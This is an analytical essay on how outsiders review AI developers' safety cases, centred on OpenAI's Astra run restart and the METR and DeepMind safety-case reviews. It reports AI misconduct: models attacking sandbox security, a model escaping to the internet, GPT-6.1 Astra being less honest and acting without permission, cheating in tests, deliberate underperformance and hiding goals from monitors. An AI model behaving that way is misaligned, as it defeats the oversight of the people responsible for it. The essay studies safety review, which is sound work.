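| Review before internal use or release | OpenAI, sometimes with its Safety Advisory Group | None named |
| Oversight | Safety and Security Committee | Partly: its members sit on the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation |
| Disclosure after an incident | OpenAI | Outsiders can read what it publishes |

The oversight committee is the closest thing to an outside check within OpenAI's own structure. Paul Christiano, an adviser to the US government who had worked at OpenAI until 2021, joined it in September. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that, on joining, Christiano said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. An overseer willing to say that in public is unlikely to approve the company's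 decisions without scrutiny. But OpenAI describes the committee as overseeing decisions, which is a weaker role than having to approve each one.

OpenAI's proposals for the whole industry also don't say who would judge whether a company has shown that its safeguards are adequate. According to InfoCom, OpenAI said in September that the international standards it wanted were not meant as a licensing system, a compulsory review before release or a way of approving models. Two months later its leaders proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit. InfoCom notes that they didn't specify how anyone would enforce this or what role governments would play.

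The Anthropic risk report that METR reviewed in 2025 covered models already in use, so the review came too late to affect their release. Under OpenAI's plan, a safety case comes before a run continues, when a refusal could still prevent harm. Anthropic's approach has the advantage, however, that outsiders examined the argument and published their disagreements. A safety case written earlier helps only if someone independent reads it in time to object.

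### The August restart

Christiano also said the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". OpenAI's decision to restart its largest reinforcement learning run did poorly by that test.

On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical cyberattack ability. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model at that level needs adequate safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. After the Hugging Face attack, the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and it kept the largest run on hold for longer. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, not just a reaction to the attack.

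OpenAI restarted the training run on 28 August, ten days after saying it wanted more evidence of alignment first. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, explains only that the restart followed new safety and security requirements. It doesn't say who approved the restart, what the smaller experiments had found or whether anyone outside the company had checked.

The post does contain alignment evidence about Astra. In one evaluation, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. That is a big improvement, but the large run was for future versions of Astra, and OpenAI didn't explain how far the result would apply to them.

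董's *OpenAI押注Astra* relays a TIME report that OpenAI found new safety problems while training another unreleased model and paused that run until it had new safeguards. It is unclear whether this pause and the hold involved the same run. If so, a reviewer would have wanted to know what the problems were and whether the new requirements fixed them, but OpenAI explained neither in its posts.

In September, about three weeks after the restart, a research model reached the internet. The incident shows that the company's research environment still had a serious security flaw after the August hardening, which outside testers might have found earlier. It doesn't prove that the restart was a mistake, since the model may have come from a different run.

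A reviewer following Townsend's logic would have mostly trusted OpenAI's account of the hold, because delaying the run was expensive for OpenAI. The reviewer would have concentrated on the restart instead. OpenAI explained at length why it had slowed down but gave only a couple of sentences on why it could go ahead. It published its safety-case guidelines a month later, so outsiders cannot assume that the restart met them.

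### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI gave more specific reasons for dropping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra, pushed ahead without permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. The passages that thezvi quotes from the interview don't include scores, the number of tests, or the level at which OpenAI would have released the model.

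Researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, and the company then decided against the release. It is unclear from the quoted account who made that decision or whether anyone used a veto. An outsider could verify that the release didn't happen, but would have needed access to the model or its test results to check whether deception was the real reason.

There is little reason to suspect OpenAI of inventing the problem, since the announcement was embarrassing and gave rivals an opportunity. But the decision is weaker evidence that safety review can overrule commercial interests. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called it part of the "normal course" of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. An assistant that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as a safety concern, so a company that cared only about sales might also have shelved it. OpenAI also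 hoped to train further models from the same base, so it lost less than if it had abandoned the whole project. The August hold put the company's willingness to accept a loss to a harder test, and the restart did the same for its evidence.

### What a request has to contain

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows how much information a reviewer can lack even when a developer publishes a careful argument. The paper examined Google DeepMind's case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro wasn't able to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the case had influenced the decision to deploy the model. The case didn't define "severe harm", so they had to write their own definition. They also couldn't tell whether "the model" included the tools and memory attached to it, or whether "internal deployment" meant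 a few teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

A developer could have settled each of these points in a sentence or two. The table lists the minimum that any request should include, with invented entries for a training run like the one OpenAI restarted.

| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Decision sought | Permission to continue the run for 30 days or up to a stated amount of compute, with no internal use of the model |
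| Exact version | Checkpoint 14, with its listed tools, sandbox version and monitoring settings |
| Claim | The chance that the model reaches the live internet during those 30 days is below 1% |
| Evidence | Every escape test on that checkpoint, with the number of attempts and the inconclusive results |
| Known doubts | The model may underperform in tests on purpose; the dissenting report, in full |
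| What would invalidate the case | Any successful escape, a new tool, or a score above a stated level on a hacking test |

The written case must identify the exact model version tested, because safety can get worse from one model to the next. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, was less honest than GPT-6 Astra, so a developer that used the older model's results to support releasing the newer one would have overstated the newer model's honesty.

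The evidence should include the number of attempts, because a perfect record can mean very little. If a model never escapes in n independent tests, its true escape rate per test could be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. That limit is about 10% after 30 clean tests and about 0.1% after 3,000. Even 3,000 tests wouldn't establish the 30-day claim in the table if the model had thousands of chances to escape in that time. At 0.1% per chance, a model with 1,000 independent chances would have a 63% probability of escaping at least once. The developer would also have to argue that the tests resembled the real opportunities and that the model was trying to escape during them.

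A case for an AI model can also expire quickly. DeepMind's case relies on its models lacking certain abilities, and its reviewers pointed out that developers are working to add some of these, such as a model's awareness of its own situation. The reviewers wanted the case to explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid. If the developer writes those conditions down beforehand, a reviewer can later check whether one has occurred without reopening the whole argument.

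## Questioning the justification

A reviewer can question a developer's case as soon as it is written down, without running any tests. In early 2026, outsiders questioned safety arguments from Anthropic and Google DeepMind in detail. METR could ask Anthropic's staff questions throughout its reviews, while the people who examined DeepMind's case had almost no contact with the company. Comparing the two gives a fairly good idea of which faults a careful outsider can find by reading and which can be found only when the developer answers questions.

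### The survey behind Anthropic's claim

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Claude model, automating research and development (R&D). A model that could do researchers' jobs might speed up AI development dramatically, or speed up work on weapons. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and that AI research would give early warning of automation in other fields.

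Opus 4.6 had by then reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous ability, and a test that a model passes can't show what it is unable to do, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an L4, Anthropic's entry-level research grade, within three months. Staff were to assume modest improvements to the model's tools and scaffolding, the software that lets it act on its own.

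Eleven people gave the most reassuring answer about whether Opus 4.6 met the threshold. Three others thought it likely, and two thought it already possible. Anthropic went back to those five and concluded that they had been judging an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

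METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists many reasons why this result can't support the claim. The simplest is that the lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic would have reported the same result whether all 16 staff put the chance at 40% or at 1%.

If a model has a 40% chance of having an ability, the chance of catastrophe is lower, because the ability would not always lead to one. Suppose "very low" means one in a thousand. If the chance of the ability is 1%, Anthropic needs to show that the ability would lead to catastrophe no more than one time in ten. If the chance is 40%, it needs to show no more than one time in 400, which is much harder. The survey doesn't show which of these Anthropic has to argue. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%" or letting staff write in any percentage.

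Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied higher risk. METR worried that staff might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form. It rated the issue minor because nothing in the summaries it saw suggested that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. The choice of whom to ask seems a bigger problem than the pressure. If some staff misread the question, some of the 11 reassuring answers may have been mistaken too. Townsend's lender checks the claims that benefit the borrower, whereas Anthropic accepted the reassuring answers without checking them. However, Anthropic had published the original split in the model's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, so readers could see that five people had first answered differently.

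The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title included ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety rules that brings stricter requirements, and staff read in the introduction that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached that level. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

METR also doubted the method itself. Its randomised trials of AI's effect on software developers' productivity had left it sceptical that people can judge such effects on their own work. It was more sceptical still that staff could judge how much a model they had barely used would gain from better tools. In a post about one of its own surveys, METR (2026) called surveys cheap and useful for some otherwise intractable questions, but said that people have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions accurately.

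Even a perfect survey would not have completed the argument, because Anthropic gave no explicit reason to think that models would automate AI research before they automated dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity. METR thought this was probably true, but the conclusion covered R&D in any field, so Anthropic needed to argue for it.

A model also doesn't have to replace researchers to speed up research. METR gives the example of a model that does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results while people choose the direction. If choosing the direction takes a tenth of a team's time, the same people could in principle direct ten times as much research, given enough compute. Anthropic could therefore be right that Opus 4.6 was nowhere near full automation and still have missed a dangerous speed-up in research.

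### What METR could read and what it had to ask for

Anthropic gave METR a private document with the survey questions, details of the follow-ups, an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring for signs of faster AI research. The table groups the objections by what METR needed to make them.

| Objection | METR's rating | What METR needed |
|---|---|---|
| No argument that AI research gives early warning for other fields | Significant | The public report |
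| Research could speed up greatly before full automation | Significant | The public report |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor | The public report |
| Staff may misjudge AI's effect on their work | Significant | METR's own earlier trials |
| Follow-ups may have pushed answers towards low risk | Minor | The public system card, with private summaries of the follow-ups |
| The lowest answer was "<50%" | Significant | The questionnaire |
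| The title and wording may have steered people | Minor | The questionnaire |
| The report left out the word "modest" | Minor, later dropped | The questionnaire |
| One person never answered the question directly | Significant, later dropped | Anthropic's account of individual answers |

Anyone who sees the questionnaire can spot the fault in its answer scale without knowing machine learning or having access to the model. But METR depended on Anthropic to share the questionnaire. A developer could easily remove this dependence by publishing its survey forms, which contain little that a rival or an attacker could use.

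The missing answer was much harder to spot because Anthropic's public statement about the survey sounded complete. Only someone who asked what had happened with each of the five could have learned that one of them never directly said the model fell short. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may well be true, but an accurate summary would have said that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up, and one hadn't answered. METR (2026) said in the summary of its original review that Anthropic had miscounted a missing response as a negative one. Something similar had happened with METR's 2025 question about training pressure, when a confident first statement weakened after someone asked for the details behind it.

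METR received the private document on 6 March and delivered two versions of its review on 27 April. The updated version leaves out two objections because METR expected Anthropic to correct its report by stating that one person hadn't answered directly and by describing the scaffolding improvements as "modest". Four significant issues and three minor ones remained. Two corrections of wording are little to show for seven weeks of questioning, although METR's suggestions could improve later surveys. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but let METR publish it without redactions.

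METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. The private material helped, particularly the examples of Opus 4.6's mistakes, but METR also needed evidence from outside the company. This came from its own tests of the model and from months of public use without any credible report that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. Without this outside evidence, METR would have asked Anthropic for much more, and might have raised some of its objections to "critical", the rating for a fault serious enough to make it reject the conclusion.

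A reviewer can't count on this kind of support. METR might have tested the model before release, but there were months of public use only because Anthropic had already released it. Outsiders would never get such evidence for a model that a company uses only internally. The review also covered models only up to Opus 4.6, so it didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model.

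### Reading DeepMind's case from outside

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review with far less access. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in all. They worked from published material, except that DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. They used Assurance 2.0, which breaks a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. Under this method, reviewers accept the case only when no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

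DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and where it is running) to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. If both claims are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through misalignment. But if a model can do severe harm without much stealth, its failure on stealth tests does not show that it is safe.

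The reviewers themselves defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. DeepMind hadn't precisely defined top human-level stealth or basic situational awareness either, although its argument depends on whether a model has reached those levels.

The reviewers also found that DeepMind stated its main claim inconsistently. It wrote in its diagram that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but in its abstract that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of it. Most of the text covers only harm through scheming, in which the model secretly pursues its own aims. A model might also cause harm without scheming, for instance if thousands of copies made the same mistake at once. The reviewers understood that DeepMind intended the claim to cover both kinds of harm, on the assumption that human oversight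 would prevent severe harm either way, so the quality of that oversight was central to the argument.

#### Defeaters and counterexamples

A defeater is a specific doubt that breaks a step in the argument unless someone answers it. Two of the reviewers went through every element of DeepMind's argument, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. They attached each doubt to the claim it threatened, so a decision-maker could see what would fail if the doubt was correct. For example, they challenged the claim that harm requires situational awareness by objecting that the people using a model may tell it what it needs to know, or give it an account with too many privileges.

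The reviewers' appendix lists 20 defeaters, and for 10 of them the reviewers were asking DeepMind to answer doubts it had already noted in its own paper. DeepMind knew, for instance, that an AI might act too fast for human overseers and that commercial pressure might lead a developer to weaken oversight. It still expected its case to hold in the near future, but it didn't estimate how much risk these doubts left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

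DeepMind based its claim about stealth on a comparison with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. DeepMind labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in the paper. They also looked for people who had caused severe harm under ordinary oversight without hiding anything.

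On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Each company had privileged access to important systems, and its ordinary controls failed to stop a bad change even though the change was not exceptionally stealthy.

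Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so only CrowdStrike counts. But one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that people under ordinary oversight "cannot" cause severe harm. DeepMind could reply that both incidents were accidents and that its argument was about deliberate sabotage. This reply has some force, since a saboteur has to get a harmful change past colleagues who might be looking for one. But CrowdStrike shows how much damage a single accepted change can do, and getting one change accepted takes much less skill than hiding a long campaign.

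#### Counting the evidence again

DeepMind had published its tests, so the reviewers could see what each one measured. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests checked whether a model would notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the 11 as about three distinct tests. They thought only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim.

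Overlap like this can make weak evidence look overwhelming. Suppose, for illustration, that a model without situational awareness is 1.5 times as likely to fail a test as a model with it. Starting from even odds, 11 independent failures would raise the probability that the model lacks awareness to about 99%, but three independent failures would raise it only to about 77%.

The reviewers considered quantifying the evidence in this way but judged the inputs too subjective, so they used verbal ratings instead. They found moderate support for the claim that the model did badly on these particular tasks, and weak support for the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use. A model might fail because it uses tools poorly, or because it understood the situation and chose not to act. The two people who did this work found it valuable for examining the evidence from different angles, but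 said its outputs weren't directly useful.

#### Counter-cases

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases. A counter-case is a structured argument that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion. It doesn't have to show that the system will cause harm, which suits an outsider, who can often show that an argument is flawed without knowing whether the system is dangerous.

One counter-case criticized DeepMind's reliance on tests because DeepMind had acknowledged that a model might underperform on purpose but had done nothing to rule this out. The reviewers added that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need about three billion clean tests to establish that, and even those would be weak evidence if the model was deliberately underperforming.

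Another counter-case concerned human oversight, which DeepMind had described only in general terms, without specifying who would review the model's work or how quickly they could stop it. Against DeepMind's argument, the reviewers could use its own tests, in which models had swayed people's decisions without detection between 35% and 56% of the time. The last counter-case was that DeepMind had offered evidence only about the model, whereas aviation and nuclear power also require evidence about how the organisation develops and runs its systems.

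Perhaps no AI developer could meet these standards today. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's natural wish to believe it was safe, and reviewers who start that way will probably find gaps in any AI safety case. These reviewers accepted that the gaps they found reflected the state of the field. A decision-maker would learn from their review that DeepMind hadn't proved its claim, but would get little help in judging how likely Gemini 2.5 Pro was to cause harm.

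The reviewers lost time because they lacked contact with DeepMind. Many of their concerns were evident when they first read the case, before the structured work began. They wrote that with quick access to DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing. Instead they built their own model of the system, with 11 components such as memory, tools and monitors, and concluded that DeepMind's tests covered only one component, the language model.

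DeepMind may have had a fuller, unpublished analysis of hazards, but the reviewers couldn't find out. The reviewers don't say what comments, if any, DeepMind made on their draft, and DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a reply. The review also came very late. DeepMind published the case in May 2025 and limited it to the model's immediate successors within four months, but the reviewers' paper is dated April 2026.

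### Answers only the developer could give

In March 2026 METR also published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which assessed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. This review was much more favourable than METR's later review of the R&D section. METR agreed or mostly agreed with 14 of the 15 claims it rated. It asked for more information on over two dozen points, and Anthropic answered and revised its report, all within about three weeks. METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones.

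METR could have raised some of those questions from the text alone. For instance, Anthropic had argued that dangerous goals would mostly come from reinforcement learning, and METR objected that they might also arise in earlier training. METR could not have answered other questions just by reading the text carefully.

Anthropic had scanned its training environments for tasks that reward a model for seeking power. METR first rated the lack of information about this scan a significant issue. Anthropic then shared more of the results and disclosed that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments, which staff had given a basic manual check instead. METR downgraded the issue to minor. A reviewer could not have discovered the failed scans by checking the logic of the public argument.

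Another answer concerned SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Opus 4.6 had scored much better than earlier models, but Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments had methodological problems and that the true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to hide what it was doing, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had problems nobody had caught. A reviewer who treated each answer separately would have missed the second implication.

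When a developer answers a criticism privately, the reviewer may also drop it without the public learning why. Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models, and METR initially objected that Anthropic hadn't explained the change. METR withdrew the objection after Anthropic explained the change in correspondence, but Anthropic's report didn't include the explanation. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of an explanation they can't see, and METR had to trust Anthropic's account.

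The survey of 16 employees appeared in this report too. METR called Anthropic's description of the result a minor issue here, while the R&D review included significant objections to the survey itself. The difference makes sense because the sabotage argument depended less on the survey. It also drew on tests of the model's behaviour and on the company's monitoring. METR still thought the survey wouldn't reliably catch dangerous new abilities, and one of its two main objections was the lack of firm evidence about the limits of Opus 4.6.

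METR's other main objection was to Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the company's tests. This was the only claim METR was uncertain about. Anthropic's staff couldn't have settled the question, however open they were. A model may recognise that a scenario is artificial and behave well for that reason. METR had also seen misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment hadn't caught. In its capability tests, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different equipment and checks for the two models.

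Progress on that question requires experiments. METR recommended training a model to disguise its reasoning, to see how well it could do so, and reserving some tests that Anthropic never uses to improve its models. In the meantime, METR relied on the same outside support as in the R&D review. It said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

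Anthropic's next risk reports may not get this much attention. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors, can request an outside review of a risk report. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the trust had not done so for the August 2026 report.

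## Demanding the calculations and running them again

A reviewer can check a number in three ways. The easiest is to read the result and the requester's explanation of it, which is roughly what METR did in 2025 with Anthropic's estimate of effective compute. A reviewer who has the requester's inputs and formula can re-run the calculation to find arithmetic mistakes and see how much the result changes when an input changes. The most demanding check is to calculate the number from the raw measurements behind those inputs, which also lets the reviewer use a different method.

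In the United States, a company that wants approval for a new drug gives the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a record for each patient in its main trials, along with its own analysis. The agency's statisticians can repeat that analysis, change its assumptions or replace it with their own.

Suppose a company gives a drug to 100 patients and a placebo to another 100. Twenty people stop taking the drug because it makes them ill, and the company leaves them out of its analysis. Sixty of the remaining 80 improve, which is 75%, against 60% on the placebo. A reviewer who re-runs the company's calculation gets 75% again, but one with a record for every patient can count the twenty dropouts as failures, which lowers the drug's rate to 60%, the same as the placebo's. Counting them as failures is debatable too, since some of them might have improved, but the reviewer can now see that the drug's whole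 advantage depends on how the dropouts are treated.

Full transcripts, which show what the model wrote and did in each test, are the closest thing AI testing has to patient records. Suppose a developer reports no escapes in 3,000 tests of a sandbox, which puts the true rate below about 0.1%. If a reviewer reads the transcripts and finds that a broken tool stopped the model from trying anything in 2,000 of those tests, only 1,000 tests count and the limit rises to about 0.3%.

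Raw data can also be wrong, so FDA inspectors visit some of the hospitals and clinics that ran a trial and compare the company's data with the original files. Someone reviewing an AI developer could similarly take logs straight from the developer's servers instead of accepting transcripts the developer picked.

### An invented request for 10 million chip-hours

Compute suits this kind of check because a reviewer can do much of the calculation on paper. In an example with invented numbers, a developer asks for 10 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour) to train a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the active ones are those it uses for a given token.

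Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. Two of these produce the model's prediction, and the other four work out how to adjust the parameters. The run therefore needs

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

Suppose each chip can in theory perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, so the developer gets only a fraction of that speed, called the utilisation. At 40% utilisation the run takes about 4.2 million chip-hours, and at 25% it takes about 6.7 million. The developer still has to explain between 3.3 and 5.8 million chip-hours.

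The extra chip-hours may be legitimate, since hardware fails, runs restart, and researchers test ideas on small models before committing to a large one. But if utilisation is 40%, 10 million chip-hours would be enough for 2.4 times the training that the developer described. A reviewer who approved the total without asking about the remainder would unknowingly have approved a much bigger model or a long stretch of extra training. This surplus is another case of Niskanen's "fat", but here it can add to the risk as well as the cost.

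| Input | What a change does | What the reviewer could demand |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | Doubling them doubles the compute | The model's configuration file and a checkpoint |
| Training tokens | Doubling them doubles the compute | Logs of the data fed to the model |
| Speed of each chip | A less precise number format can roughly double it | The chip model and the number format |
| Utilisation | A fall from 40% to 25% adds 2.5 million chip-hours | Tokens processed per second during a short test |
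| Failed runs and restarts | Adds to the total directly | Job records from the last large run |
| Side experiments | Adds to the total directly | A list with a budget for each |

The manufacturer publishes the chip's speed, but before the run only the developer knows the other inputs to the calculation. The reviewer can measure one of them, utilisation, fairly easily. If 10,000 chips train this model at 40% utilisation, they process about 6.7 million tokens a second, compared with about 4.2 million at 25%. An hour of observation would be enough to tell the two apart.

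A developer that wanted a generous allowance could run the test with poor settings, so the reviewer should compare the result with records from earlier runs. The direction of the bias depends on what the number is for. A developer asking for chips gains by claiming low utilisation, because it then seems to need more of them. If a law applies only above a certain amount of training compute, the same developer would want to report a low total.

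### Why reinforcement learning is harder to check

This arithmetic works because the developer knows in advance how many tokens the model will read. But in reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data by attempting tasks, and nobody knows beforehand how much it will write.

Suppose the same model makes 64 attempts at each of a million tasks and writes 20,000 tokens per attempt, for a total of 1.28 trillion tokens. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six, so the run needs roughly 10²⁴ operations. At 40% utilisation throughout, that is about 0.7 million chip-hours.

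But a model writes one token at a time, which often leaves chips badly underused. If utilisation falls to 5% during writing, the writing takes 1.4 million of the run's roughly 2 million chip-hours, although it accounts for only a quarter of the operations. A reviewer who applied a single utilisation figure to the whole run would wrongly conclude that the developer was asking for almost three times what it needed.

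The length of an attempt can also change during the run. If a model learns to reason for longer, its attempts might grow from 20,000 tokens to 40,000, which would double the compute needed with no change to the plan. The developer may also discard some attempts before training on the rest, or grade them with a second large model, which needs compute of its own. Even an honest forecast could easily be wrong by a factor of two. This is another reason to approve a run in stages, with a new forecast once the reviewer has measured the length of the early attempts.

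In a reinforcement learning run, changing what the graders reward takes almost no compute, yet it may change the model's behaviour more than doubling the run's compute would. The reviewer therefore needs the graders' instructions and a sample of scored attempts as well as the chip-hours.

### What supercomputer panels ask for

Scientists have long had to justify the chip-hours they request on public supercomputers. In the United States, INCITE allocates time on some of the Department of Energy's largest machines, and ACCESS, which replaced XSEDE in 2022, allocates time on a wider range of university machines. Applicants making large requests have to explain how they arrived at the amount and show how well their software runs on many processors at once.

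Scientists applying for computer time show how efficiently their code uses extra processors with a scaling test, in which they time the same job on more and more processors. Suppose a job takes 100 hours on 1,000 processors, or 100,000 processor-hours. If it takes 50 hours on 2,000 processors, it uses the same number of processor-hours and the scientists get their answer sooner. If it takes 80 hours, it uses 160,000 processor-hours because the extra processors are idle much of the time. A panel can then offer 100,000 processor-hours and tell the applicants to use the smaller number of processors. Panels can also recommend less time than applicants request in a sound proposal, only because others with good proposals want the same machine.

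An AI reviewer could copy the scaling test without much difficulty. The panels' other advantage, access to usage records, is harder to reproduce. They work for programmes that run the machines or can see the records, so they can check how much time an applicant used last year. A developer that owns its data centre keeps those records itself. If it rents the chips, a reviewer should ask for the cloud company's billing records as a second source.

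These panels also review scientific merit and efficiency, but a very efficient training run can still be dangerous. Their methods would help a reviewer find out what a developer is asking for. Whether the request should go ahead depends on its risks, and calculations of risk are much less certain.

### Davis-Besse

In 2001, an American nuclear regulator redid an operator's risk calculation and found the risk to be nearly eight times as high, but still gave the operator about half of the extra time it wanted.

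In 2001 FirstEnergy ran the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Sixty-nine metal tubes, called nozzles, passed through the steel lid of its reactor. That spring, the operator of a plant in South Carolina found cracks running around several of its nozzles. Such a crack can make a nozzle snap off, letting cooling water escape through the hole. In August the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked operators of similar plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait.

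An inspection required shutting down the reactor. FirstEnergy asked to wait until 31 March 2002, when it already planned to stop for refuelling. Shutting down earlier would have cost more, mainly because the company would have had to buy replacement power for longer, according to the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2006) with FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary.

In *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), Congress's auditors at the GAO reconstructed the NRC's decision with help from three nuclear engineering professors. The risk calculation multiplied the chance that a nozzle would break off in a given year by the chance that the emergency systems would then fail to prevent damage to the reactor core.

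To estimate how much core damage risk the delay would add, FirstEnergy looked at five similar reactors, where operators had found 16 leaking nozzles. It assumed that every leak had appeared within the last two fuel cycles, a combined 15 years of operation, which gave about 1.1 leaks per reactor per year. It then allowed for the chance that inspectors would miss a crack and that the crack would grow until the nozzle snapped, and put the chance of a snapped nozzle at about 1 in 390 a year. It put the chance of the emergency systems then failing at about 1 in 370, so the delay would add a core damage risk of about 1 in 143,000 a year.

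NRC staff reworked the first number. They kept FirstEnergy's assumptions about how cracks grow but gave the company no credit for the chance that its 1996 inspection would have found one. The chance of a nozzle breaking off rose to 3.4% a year, about 13 times FirstEnergy's figure. An NRC official then cut it to 2%, arguing that this was a best estimate and 3.4% a cautious one. Multiplying 2% by FirstEnergy's 1 in 370 gave an added risk of about 1 in 18,500 a year. Over the seven weeks that the NRC eventually allowed, that comes to 7 in a million, which the agency rounded down to 5. Together, the cut to 2% and the rounding lowered the estimate by more than half.

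Even the reduced figure was five times the threshold in the guidance the NRC had chosen to use. Under that guidance, the agency would generally refuse a change that added a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year or more. NRC officials told GAO that the risk was acceptable because it would last only seven weeks and because the agency had allowed much higher risks at other plants. They also disputed that they had used the 5-in-a-million figure, although it appears in the assessment they later sent to FirstEnergy.

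The NRC had drafted an order to shut the plant. At the end of November it told FirstEnergy about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to change its mind. FirstEnergy replied the next day with several offers, including a shutdown by 16 February and a slightly lower operating temperature, and the NRC accepted within days. One official called the measures "window dressing". NRC staff did think that having a dedicated operator ready to switch on the emergency equipment by hand would reduce the risk significantly. After approving the delay, they learned that FirstEnergy had planned to give this job to someone who already had other duties.

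How much the calculation mattered is unclear. Some officials told GAO that they had accepted the February date largely because of the risk estimate, while another had ignored it. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had based much of its decision on a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC disputed this, and GAO couldn't settle the matter because the agency had kept no record of its key meetings.

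#### What the calculation left out

After Davis-Besse shut down, FirstEnergy removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the reactor lid and found three cracked nozzles, consistent with NRC staff's prediction. It also found a hole the size of a pineapple. Plants dissolve boric acid in the cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction. The acid had leaked through a crack and eaten through six inches of steel, down to a thin lining not designed to hold the pressure. In 2004 the NRC estimated that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

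The NRC recalculated the risk for the year before the discovery, and its *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) allows a comparison with the earlier figures.

| | FirstEnergy, 2001 | NRC, 2001 | NRC, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance a year that a nozzle breaks off | 0.26% | 2% | About 1% |
| Chance a year that the damaged lid leaks in some other way | Left out | Left out | 17% for a small break, 0.5% for a medium one, 3% for a large one |
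| Added chance a year of core damage | 1 in 143,000 | 1 in 18,500 | About 1 in 170 |

The core damage figures aren't strictly comparable, since the 2005 analysis also covers two faults in the emergency equipment that were found after the shutdown. For the damaged lid alone, the NRC put the added risk above 1 in 10,000, at least about twice its 2001 estimate. But its 2001 figure for a nozzle breaking off was, if anything, too pessimistic. The agency had analyzed the accident it was worried about reasonably well but had left out corrosion completely.

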